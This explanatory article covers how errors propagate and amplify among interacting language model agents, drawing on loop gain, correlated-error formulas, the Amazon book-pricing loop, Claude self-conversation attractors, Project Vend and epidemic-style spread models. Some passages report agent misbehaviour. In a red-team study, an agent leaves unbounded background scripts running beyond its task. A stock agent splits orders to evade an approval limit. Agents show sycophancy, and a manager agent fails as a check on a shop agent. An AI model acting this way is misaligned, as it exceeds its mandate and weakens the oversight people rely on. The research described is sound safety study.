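# Runaway feedback and error amplification among interacting language model agents

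## How one agent's mistake can come back stronger

Runaway feedback among language model agents happens when one agent's error, bias or hostile act enters what other agents read, comes back in what they write, and grows each time the cycle repeats. The same arithmetic makes a microphone howl when it is in front of its own loudspeaker. This matters more now because companies have begun to run language models in groups.

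A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A language model agent is such a model acting in steps, using tools or sending messages, with its earlier context carried forward. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes an agent as a model plus software that turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back to it, and stores what it will need later. Many agents repeat a cycle in which the model writes a plan, takes an action such as a database query, reads the result and plans again. Even a single agent therefore has a feedback loop, because its earlier output is part of its later input.

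Organisations connect agents for ordinary reasons. When a company hires someone, for example, the human resources agent has to coordinate with the IT agent that sets up accounts and the finance agent that sets up pay.

### What connects them

The simplest connection between agents is a message. In some systems, a central agent hands out tasks and collects the results; in others, every agent reads every other agent's messages. This pattern of who reads whose output is called the group's topology, and it determines how many agents one bad message can reach.

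A shared file works differently because a mistake in it can remain after the agent that made it has shut down. If an agent writes a wrong figure into a project document, the figure is still there for whoever opens the document next. False information can persist in conversation too. In the experiments of *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents kept relaying false evidence after the agent that planted it had left. A mistake on a shared forum can also spread more widely, since one post may have hundreds of readers.

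When an agent sells in a market, the price drops, and other agents see only the lower price, not who sold or why. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that one agent's output in a market instantly becomes another's input. Ordinary trading programs had this property long before language models did. The standard example is the 2010 crash, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars from US markets.

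### Why a message becomes a premise

Reid and colleagues think an agent usually does not check everything it reads, though in principle it could. A human colleague might question a dubious number, they write, while an agent typically accepts it as "a valid premise for its own work". *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) similarly describes how an unfaithful statement becomes part of the shared context and later agents build on it.

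Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured how often a message from another agent turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They gave a receiving agent a task together with evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database, and compared its answers with and without a message from an agent that had already tried the same task. Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, the receivers could solve 2,667 items without the message. When they saw the message, they got 297 of those items (11.1%) wrong. For the worst pairing of model and benchmark, the figure was 32%. The team audited 82 of these reversals and found that in 77 the receiver had switched to exactly the wrong answer in the message.

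Deference to a teammate does not explain the reversals well. Their rate did not change significantly when the researchers relabelled the message as unverified tool output or removed its source altogether. Telling the receiver to put the evidence first did not help, nor did letting it answer before it saw the message. The message's conclusion was what changed the answers. When the researchers reversed the conclusion but kept the citations and step-by-step format, accuracy fell if they had made a right conclusion wrong and rose if they had made a wrong one right, in all 11 combinations they tried.

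The habit also has benefits, and an agent that distrusted all its input would perform worse. Messages corrected many answers that the receiver would otherwise have got wrong, and when the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. The receivers in this study, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to GLM-5, are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger senders made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still lead a receiver to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

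### Propagation, amplification, runaway and correlated errors

Propagation means that an error passes from one agent to another, whether or not it grows. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a useful criterion for it. The false claim must become a commitment or a working premise in the second agent's output, so quoting the claim in order to reject it does not count.

An agent that receives another agent's error does not always adopt it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes at a handoff: the receiver adopts the sender's error, corrects it, or overrides a sender who was right. An earlier method for estimating risk assumed that a riskier sender could only make the receiver riskier. The new estimator learns separate effects for correct and wrong senders, and either effect can raise or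 lower the receiver's risk. It identified wrong final answers better than a baseline that used only the receiver's side, by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was modest, the tests used teams of four small models, and the earlier method still did better in several settings with the largest of those models.

An amplification factor is the error at the end of an interaction divided by the error at the start. If a sales forecast is 10% too high when it enters a chain of agents and 40% too high when it leaves, the factor is four. If it is still 10% too high when it leaves, the error has propagated without amplification. Researchers also use the term for a group's error divided by a single agent's. If a team fails on 30% of tasks and one agent fails on 20%, this factor is 1.5. A team may shrink every error that enters it and still do worse than one agent because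 it makes new errors of its own, so the first factor can be below one while the second is above one.

Runaway is growth around a feedback loop that continues until it hits a limit or someone outside the loop stops it. A chain of agents that ends in a finished document may badly distort what passes through it, but it cannot run away because nothing returns to the start.

Agents that share a model, a prompt or a source make correlated errors even without contact. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, researchers asked each model separately and the models still agreed. This looks the same as persuasion if only the outputs are examined. Researchers can tell them apart by running the agents again without letting them communicate, since any agreement that remains did not come from the conversation.

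### Loop gain and the $23 million textbook

Loop gain, written g, is the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance on each round. A disturbance of size d becomes d × gᵏ after k rounds. It grows without end if g is above one and dies out if g is below one.

The clearest example involves two simple pricing programs and no language model. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in a blog post in April 2011. A researcher in his laboratory had gone to Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

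Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out by reloading the page that two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each setting their price from the other's. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin so that it could buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

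One trip round the loop multiplies the price by both numbers:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

So the gain is about 1.27, or 27% a round. Eisen's figures fit this. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gives $2,198,177. Two full rounds later, bordeebook's price should be $3,536,674, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds bring it to about $23.7 million, and the actual price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. At this gain, a price doubles roughly every three rounds. A book at $135 would pass $23 million in about 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day.

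If bordeebook keeps multiplying by 1.270589, prices stop rising when profnath's multiplier is lowered to 1 ÷ 1.270589, or about 0.787, because the product of the two multipliers is then exactly one. Below that, prices fall with each round. The table starts bordeebook's price at $134.97 in each case.

| Profnath's multiplier | Loop gain | Price after 10 rounds | Price after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
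| 0.9983 | 1.268 | $1,455 | $19.7 million |
| 0.787 | 1.000 | $135 | $135 |
| 0.75 | 0.953 | $83 | $12 |

Profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% to stop the price from climbing. With profnath charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's price, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% is enough to make prices grow. The last row doesn't show a healthy market either, since the price falls towards zero. Neither program used information from outside the loop, such as what the book cost or what used copies sold for, so there was no sensible price for it to settle at.

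The end of the story shows that resetting a price only delays the next climb, while removing a seller stops it. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably stepped in, while Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credited profnath. Whoever changed the price left the pricing rules alone, and by April 23 Anderson saw it back up at $237.19. Three days later, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out, which broke the loop.

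Errors can grow large even when the gain, g, is below one. Suppose one agent in the loop has a steady bias that adds a new error of size b every round. The total error levels off at b ÷ (1 − g), which is twice b for a gain of 0.5 and ten times b for a gain of 0.9. The feedback amplifies the error without causing runaway growth, but the final level may still be high enough to do harm.

The gain among language model agents is rarely a fixed number, because it changes with the wording, the task and what is already in the context. Often what spreads is a false claim, and its spread can be measured by the number of agents relying on it. If each wrong agent's message reaches four others and a third of them adopt the claim, one wrong agent produces 1.33 new ones and the claim spreads. With two readers the figure is 0.67 and the claim fades. Wang and Saxena reach a similar result for malicious instructions.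 At published infection rates, one compromised agent can start an outbreak in a channel with ten readers, even when the agents run the model that best resisted such attacks in the benchmark they used. The growth of a false claim is limited by the number of agents left to adopt it. A lasting state in which most of a group relies on the same false claim is usually called false consensus.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

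Asking several agents the same question is a common defence against the errors of one. It works to the extent that their errors are independent, and there is a formula for how far short they fall. Take n forecasters whose errors are equally large on average, and let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, from zero (unrelated) to one (identical). Averaging n independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by n. Averaging correlated ones divides it by less, and the number of independent forecasters that would do equally well is

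n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with r = 0 are worth ten. With r = 1 they are worth one.

Wang and Saxena repeat a result based on this formula, that ten language model forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. The result comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. The researchers had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet against each other in a simulated prediction market, and measured a correlation of 0.696 between the copies' errors. The formula then gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.696) = 10 ÷ 7.264, or 1.38. As n grows, it approaches 1 ÷ r, here 1.44, so a thousand copies are worth hardly more than ten. In markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, the measured value stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. The ten-agent market was right 67.6%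 of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The agents could see the market price, so they might have been copying each other. To check, Begin and colleagues also ran models separately, with no market. Pairs of runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 across four model families. For Llama alone, the correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 in the markets without saboteurs, so trading may have added a little, but most of the correlation was present without it. The correlation between different families was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones.

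Part of the cause seems to be preference optimization, a late stage of training that adjusts a model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model released at several stages of training, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

The figure of 1.4 comes from "forecasts" that were answers to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, not predictions of real events. That test was built around common misconceptions, which models trained on similar text may well share. The largest model had 70 billion parameters. On other questions r could be much lower, so the formula is more likely to apply elsewhere than the specific value.

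Correlated errors also weaken checking, which is one of the main ways to lower a loop's gain. If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, the second is wrong on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.70, the second is wrong on 79% of those questions, so a second opinion from a copy of the same model catches about one error in five.

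People can also pick up correlated errors from a model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many forecasters may privately consult the same AI system, which is a form of social influence even though the forecasters never meet.

### The Gradient Institute's failure types

Reid and colleagues list six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of them and nobody is attacking. They use invented examples and identify mechanisms without estimating how common those mechanisms are. The list is still a good starting point, partly because some of its categories do not involve feedback.

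Cascading reliability failure begins with a mistake that a person would be unlikely to make. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent books overtime and moves workers from other products, and a logistics agent hires a fleet of trucks. The money committed because of the error grows, but strictly the error itself only propagates, since the number stays ten times too high throughout. Reid and colleagues nonetheless describe the error as amplified at each step. The example also has no feedback loop, though letting the forecasting agent treat the purchasing agent's orders as a sign of demand would easily create one.

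Conformity bias, in which an agent changes its answer because others hold a different one and not because of their evidence, contains a feedback loop. One agent states something wrong, a few others agree, and their agreement becomes a reason for the rest to agree, until the group firmly holds a claim that no member had much confidence in at first. Reid and colleagues call this positive feedback, since the pressure on the remaining agents rises with the number that have already agreed. A claim might therefore fade when one agent holds it but take over when four do. Reid and colleagues also relate the tendency to sycophancy, the readiness of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to, and expect it to be worst where no agent has the job of criticising. Gong and colleagues' finding that source labels hardly matter does not contradict this, because their receivers heard from only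 one sender. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that the same exchanges that spread an unsupported claim can also expose agents to better answers and corrections.

Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for correlated errors that bring down a whole system. For example, if five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new scheme, the system reports high confidence because all five agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity because the weakness comes from how the system was specified, and the agents need not influence each other.

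Two of the remaining types concern misunderstanding. Agents may misread each other's messages, as when one agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable" and another announces to the public that power is back. Or they may fail to allow for what other agents know and are about to do. The last type, mixed motives, comes closest to the booksellers. One agent at a retailer aims to keep products in stock, another aims to keep cash out of unsold inventory, and their conflict escalates without either making a factual mistake. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent starts splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999.

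## Two agents left talking to each other

The smallest feedback loop between agents consists of two agents that read only each other's messages and their own. Because they get no messages from anyone else and no tool results, they can tell what kind of conversation they are in only from the conversation itself.

A language model writes its next message by continuing the text so far, which includes every earlier turn. If the first agent opens a little more warmly than the occasion requires, the most likely reply is also warm, and the first agent then reads two warm messages, including its own. By the twentieth turn, the model has nineteen examples of how the two agents talk, but perhaps only one line of instructions. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last (a loop gain of 1.1 per reply), effusiveness would be about 17 times its starting level after 30 replies. A human participant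 usually interrupts this escalation unintentionally by changing the subject or asking for something.

Scott Alexander explained such drift in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) by comparing it to the way image generators tend to end in caricature when people repeatedly feed the generated pictures back in. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises his idea as each model returning a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies.

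### Claude talking to Claude

Alexander was trying to explain a finding that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in May 2025. It appeared in the system card (a report on a model's pre-release tests) for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them an open instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or messages made of blank space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to do it.

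Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages can mislead because a few conversations used far more emoji than the rest. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single transcript contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total.

Claude also reached the bliss state in automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role, but less often, in about 13% of interactions within 50 turns. One interaction began with Claude laying out a darknet network for an auditor who was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open." A task seems to weaken the drift, although these tests also differed from the open conversations in length and partner.

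The fixed length of the open conversations probably matters a good deal. When the researchers let the copies stop at any time, the conversations ended after about seven turns. By then the copies had discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual phase. So some of the strangest material may come from requiring the agents to keep writing after both had run out of things to say. Letting agents end a conversation is a very simple remedy, and here it worked without a turn limit.

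Anthropic ran the test again on a range of models for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The endings had changed:

| Model | Type of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
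| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in under 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The newer models' conversations still drifted, and each model had its own usual endpoint. Some pairs invented a small project at the start but dropped it within a few turns. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept answering each other's goodbyes. Even after one promised to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it and a turtle emoji followed.

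Anthropic's later system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) list no section on self-conversation in their contents, so it is hard to say how those models' conversations with themselves would end up.

### Attractors and the telephone game

An attractor is a state or set of states that a repeated process approaches from many starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. An attractor can also be a cycle. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a model paraphrased its own paraphrases and eventually alternated between two versions.

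Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured attractors in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using a version of the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. They gave a model a human-written text and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued the chain for 50 steps. They tested six models with each instruction and 20 starting texts, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At every step they scored the text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

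In a chain, no copy sees its own output again, so it isn't strictly a feedback loop. But changes can build up in the same way, because each copy is the same model following the same instruction on the previous copy's text. The chain also shows that drift doesn't require a long shared history, since each copy saw only the latest text.

To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

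final score = I + s × initial score

If the final text becomes the start of another chain, the same line applies again. As long as s is between −1 and 1, the scores converge on the attractor's position, I ÷ (1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s, where one means the starting score has no effect on the final score and zero means there is no pull. The position formula is the same as the one for a steady bias in a loop with gain below one, b ÷ (1 − g), with a whole 50-step chain counted as one round.

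In a hypothetical case where I is 0.3 and s is 0.5, the attractor is at 0.6 on a positivity scale from −1 to 1.

| Starting text | Start | After 50 steps | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Cheerful | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Together, the two rows look more like settling than runaway growth, because the gap between the texts halves with each chain and the cheerful text becomes less cheerful. Someone who saw only the gloomy text would conclude that an error was growing, because that text moves further from the original with each chain. Researchers therefore can't distinguish runaway growth from an attractor with a single conversation, and need to start conversations from several different places.

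Perez and colleagues found convergence in every combination of model, instruction and property. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero and had the strongest attractors. Where the texts converged often depended on the model. For example, they became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. The pull was strongest when the instruction was "continue", weaker with "take inspiration" and weakest with "rephrase", so narrowing the task is one way to damp the feedback.

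The drift can be large even when it converges. A model may show hardly any bias in a single output and still produce a very different text after 50 steps. Perez and colleagues give an example where testing single outputs would mislead someone choosing between models. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic by the ninth step.

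The method fits a single straight line, which can find only one attractor, but positivity scores for both Llama models clustered around two values, which suggests two attractors. More importantly for error amplification, none of the four scores measures whether a text is still true, so a chain could settle into a calm, readable style while carrying a false claim to the end.

### Settling into silence

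The bliss conversations are hard to explain as simple compounding. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, one of the interviewers asked about the silence at the end, and neither researcher had an answer. *The bliss attractor as entropy minimum*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts the objection that a self-reinforcing loop should produce more output, while these conversations end in blank space and single emoji.

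Attractors may explain why the messages shrink while the mood intensifies. A loop reinforces whatever features each reply copies from the last, and length need not grow along with warmth. If replies to short messages are usually a little shorter, the gain on length is below one and the messages keep shrinking. Agents tend to answer an emoji with an emoji, and a blank message leaves almost nothing to continue. This fits the single-emoji endings of the 4.6 models, though nobody seems to have tested it, for example by requiring a minimum length.

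Opinions are a better test of runaway than mood, because they could plausibly harden with every exchange. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and asked each agent to rate its position from 1 to 5 after every turn. When two copies of one model talked without assigned sides, their positions levelled off instead of continuing towards an extreme. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below the midpoint.

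Ko and Geiping also turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and found that each model's conversations ended in a region of their own. One of their tests for this is weaker than it looks, because any two groups of endpoints would pass it, even overlapping ones. It only requires the average squared distance between the groups to be greater than the spread within one of them, and that distance already includes the spread within each. The repeat runs are more convincing, because the models they retested returned to similar regions with new random seeds, and models still separated when the researchers removed the for-and-against roles.

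Conversations between two different models still drift, but they end up somewhere different than when each model talks to itself. Across 17 mixed pairs, the final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than in those self-conversations. Some models shifted more than others. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. A second model may therefore add some diversity, or it may just adopt the first one's style.

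### The manager and the shopkeeper

The agents in the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) drifted off topic even though they had a job to do. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. Anthropic then added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and curb Claudius's habit of giving things away. The two reported to each other in a private Slack channel, and staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence".

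In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement": sales had gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius repeated the announcement in capitals, called it the pinnacle of achievement and offered an "ultimate final confirmation" of its own. The $527 passed between them unchanged, while the praise around it grew. One pair of messages is thin evidence, but it looks like propagation of the figure and amplification of the tone. The repeated "final" also resembles the goodbyes that Mythos Preview could not finish.

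The drift mattered more here because Cash was supposed to be a check on Claudius. Anthropic noted that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night rambling with what it called "more aggressive prompting", but published no counts from before and after. The chats happened at night, presumably when few customers were writing, so the agents had little to respond to except each other's messages. Instead of relying on prompting, a shop could open the channel only when there is an order, a complaint or a customer's question to discuss.

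### Nine days of follow-up questions

The longest exchange of this kind was deliberate. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. The two agents in this exchange, Ash and Flux, used the model Kimi K2.5.

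The idea came from a false alarm, in which agents replied back and forth until their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. These outside messages kept the loop going, though an outside message can also end a loop by giving the agents something else to do.

The researchers then tried four ways to create a real loop. In the first, someone who did not own the agents asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. In the third, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare, but after about six minutes it sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.

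The fourth attempt worked. The researcher told each agent to reply to every message from the other by commenting on it and asking a further question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. They designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The owner eventually intervened.

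Strictly, this was an endless loop, not a runaway. Each message produced one reply, a gain of one, so traffic neither grew nor died out. With a third agent under the same instruction, every message could have drawn two replies, and traffic would have doubled each round until something failed. The first and fourth attempts differed mostly in wording. "Until nothing had changed" is a stop condition, whereas an instruction to answer every question with another question rules one out. Adding "stop after 20 messages" would probably have been enough to end the loop.

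The exchange was also inexpensive. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. But costs can grow much faster than the visible text, because a model may reread the whole conversation before each reply. A conversation of 300 messages with 200 tokens each contains 60,000 tokens, but if every reply involves rereading everything before it, the agents read about nine million in total. OpenClaw reduces this by compressing old material. A spending cap should still count what the agents read as well as what they write. A turn limit also helps, since halving the number of turns cuts the rereading by about three-quarters.

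The second attempt got past both kinds of limit. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file for staleness, so that each check would change what it was checking. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, announced "Setup Complete!" and finished its turn without looping itself. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. A cap on messages or tokens would not have stopped the scripts, which used neither. Stopping them takes a time limit on every process an agent starts, or an owner who checks what is still running.

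## A single false claim passed between cooperating agents

When agents work together, a false claim passed from one to another can end up in the finished work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted one false claim in small groups of agents and counted how many came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks tested (a framework is a software kit for connecting agents), every agent did. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes the agents made on their own, and found that answers improved on their measure of unsupported claims as other agents rewrote them.

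### Counting who relies on the claim

Xie and colleagues follow a single false statement that cannot be split into smaller claims, such as "this project uses version 2 of the library". An agent adopts the statement by relying on it, not just repeating it, so writing a program for version 2 counts even if the program never mentions the version.

The model uses probabilities because the same agents may adopt a claim in one run and ignore it in the next. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The error coverage, S(t), is the average of these probabilities over all the agents, which is the expected share of the group that has adopted the claim. The group has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen level and stays there for a set number of rounds. The second condition excludes claims that most agents adopt but drop a round later.

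Two more numbers describe the agents' behaviour:

- β (beta) is the chance that one agent holding the claim gets one of its readers to adopt it in a given round.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking a source.

Suppose agent i reads only agent j. Agent j holds the claim with probability sⱼ and passes it on with probability β, so agent i escapes with probability 1 − βsⱼ. If agent i reads several others and each has a separate chance of passing it on, it escapes only if all of them fail. The probability that at least one succeeds is

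fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − βsⱼ(t))

where ∏ means multiplying over every agent j that agent i reads. Agent i can then hold the claim in the next round for one of two reasons. Either it held the claim already and didn't drop it, or it didn't hold it and has now picked it up. Adding the two gives the update rule:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t)

For five agents that all read each other, Xie and colleagues' best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If one agent starts with the claim, the rule gives these probabilities:

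| Round | Agent that started it | Each other agent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 98% | 37% | 49% |
| 2 | 96% | 73% | 78% |
| 3 | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |

Coverage then levels off at about 97%, close to the 98% that the real agents reached. The weakest assumption is probably that every message has an independent chance of success. If two colleagues got the claim from the same source, the second message may add little, although conformity could make it count for more.

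### When a small error grows

Early on, hardly any agent holds the claim, so 1 − sᵢ is nearly one. The product also simplifies, because the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens is almost the sum of their chances. (For two chances of 1%, it is 1.99% instead of 2%.) The rule becomes

sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + β × (sum of sⱼ(t) over the agents that i reads)

In a group of five where everyone reads everyone, each agent has four readers. Adding up the rule for all five agents shows that the total is multiplied each round by

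(1 − δ) + β × 4 = 0.975 + 1.48 = 2.455

This is the loop gain for a small error. In the table, coverage grows by this factor in the first round, from 20% to 49%. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to convince.

For other topologies, the spectral radius replaces the 4. It is calculated from a grid A with a row and a column for each agent, containing a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent and a 0 elsewhere. The spectral radius, ρ(A), is the size of the grid's largest eigenvalue. It measures the factor by which the number of reading routes grows with each extra handoff, averaged over a long run. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other, the hub's message has four readers, but each worker's reply has only one. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two handoffs, which averages to a factor of 2 per handoff.

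A small error grows at first if (1 − δ) + βρ(A) is above one, which is the same as

βρ(A) > δ

The criterion comes from the study of epidemics on networks. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the standard version and credits it to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues.

The fully connected group is far above the threshold, at 1.48 against 0.025. Making agents more sceptical would bring the group below the threshold only if β fell under 0.00625, which means a claim would convince a given reader less than once in 160 rounds. Making agents drop the claim faster would not be enough. Even with δ = 1, where every agent drops the claim after one round, agents would pick it up from each other faster than they dropped it.

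These fitted values come from a test that used random codewords rather than false claims. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a codeword and counted another as infected once the codeword appeared in its output. They ran 20 trials per topology, with five agents and five rounds. Codewords make the spread easy to measure, but an agent has no reason to correct one, so δ was almost certain to be near zero. When they fitted the model to logs of real false instructions, it typically missed the observed coverage by about 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for the codewords. However, the values of β for groups where every agent reads every other were similar, at 0.27 and 0.36.

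### A chain with no way back

The "layered" group in *From Spark to Fire* consists of five agents in a line, each reading only the one immediately before it. No reading path is longer than four handoffs, so the spectral radius is zero. Any error should therefore fade according to the threshold, but coverage reached 92%.

| Topology | ρ(A) | β | δ | β × ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
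| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The threshold and the coverage after five rounds are consistent because the threshold determines whether an error can sustain itself, while coverage measures how far it has spread. At δ = 0.005, the first agent in the chain would reach an even chance of dropping the claim after about 138 rounds. The error would eventually fade, but the agents would finish their work long before then.

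The difference is clearer when δ = 1, meaning every agent forgets the claim after passing it on. In the chain, which has no feedback, the claim passes from agent to agent and is gone after the last one. In the fully connected group, it keeps circulating because agents who have forgotten it read it again in another agent's message.

The threshold also gives little indication of which of two groups will do worse in a short run. In a variant of the chain, Xie and colleagues gave each neighbouring pair a 30% chance of also having a backward link. A single backward link creates a feedback loop and raises the spectral radius from zero to at least one. But final coverage was 82%, lower than in the strict chain.

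The chain's β of 0.92 also only approximates the chance that an error survives a handoff. When fitting the model, Xie and colleagues started every agent at the group's average coverage, including the first, which reads no other agent and so can never rise above that level. The fitted β compensates for this.

For a job with a definite end, it may be more useful to drop the threshold. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn an agent takes as a separate point in a diagram. The diagram has no loops, even if the agents talk back and forth for several rounds, because no turn can influence an earlier one. The effect of an error on the final answer is then the sum of its effects along every route from where it entered. The strict chain has one route from the first agent to the last, while a fully connected group of five has 256 routes of four handoffs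 starting from any one agent.

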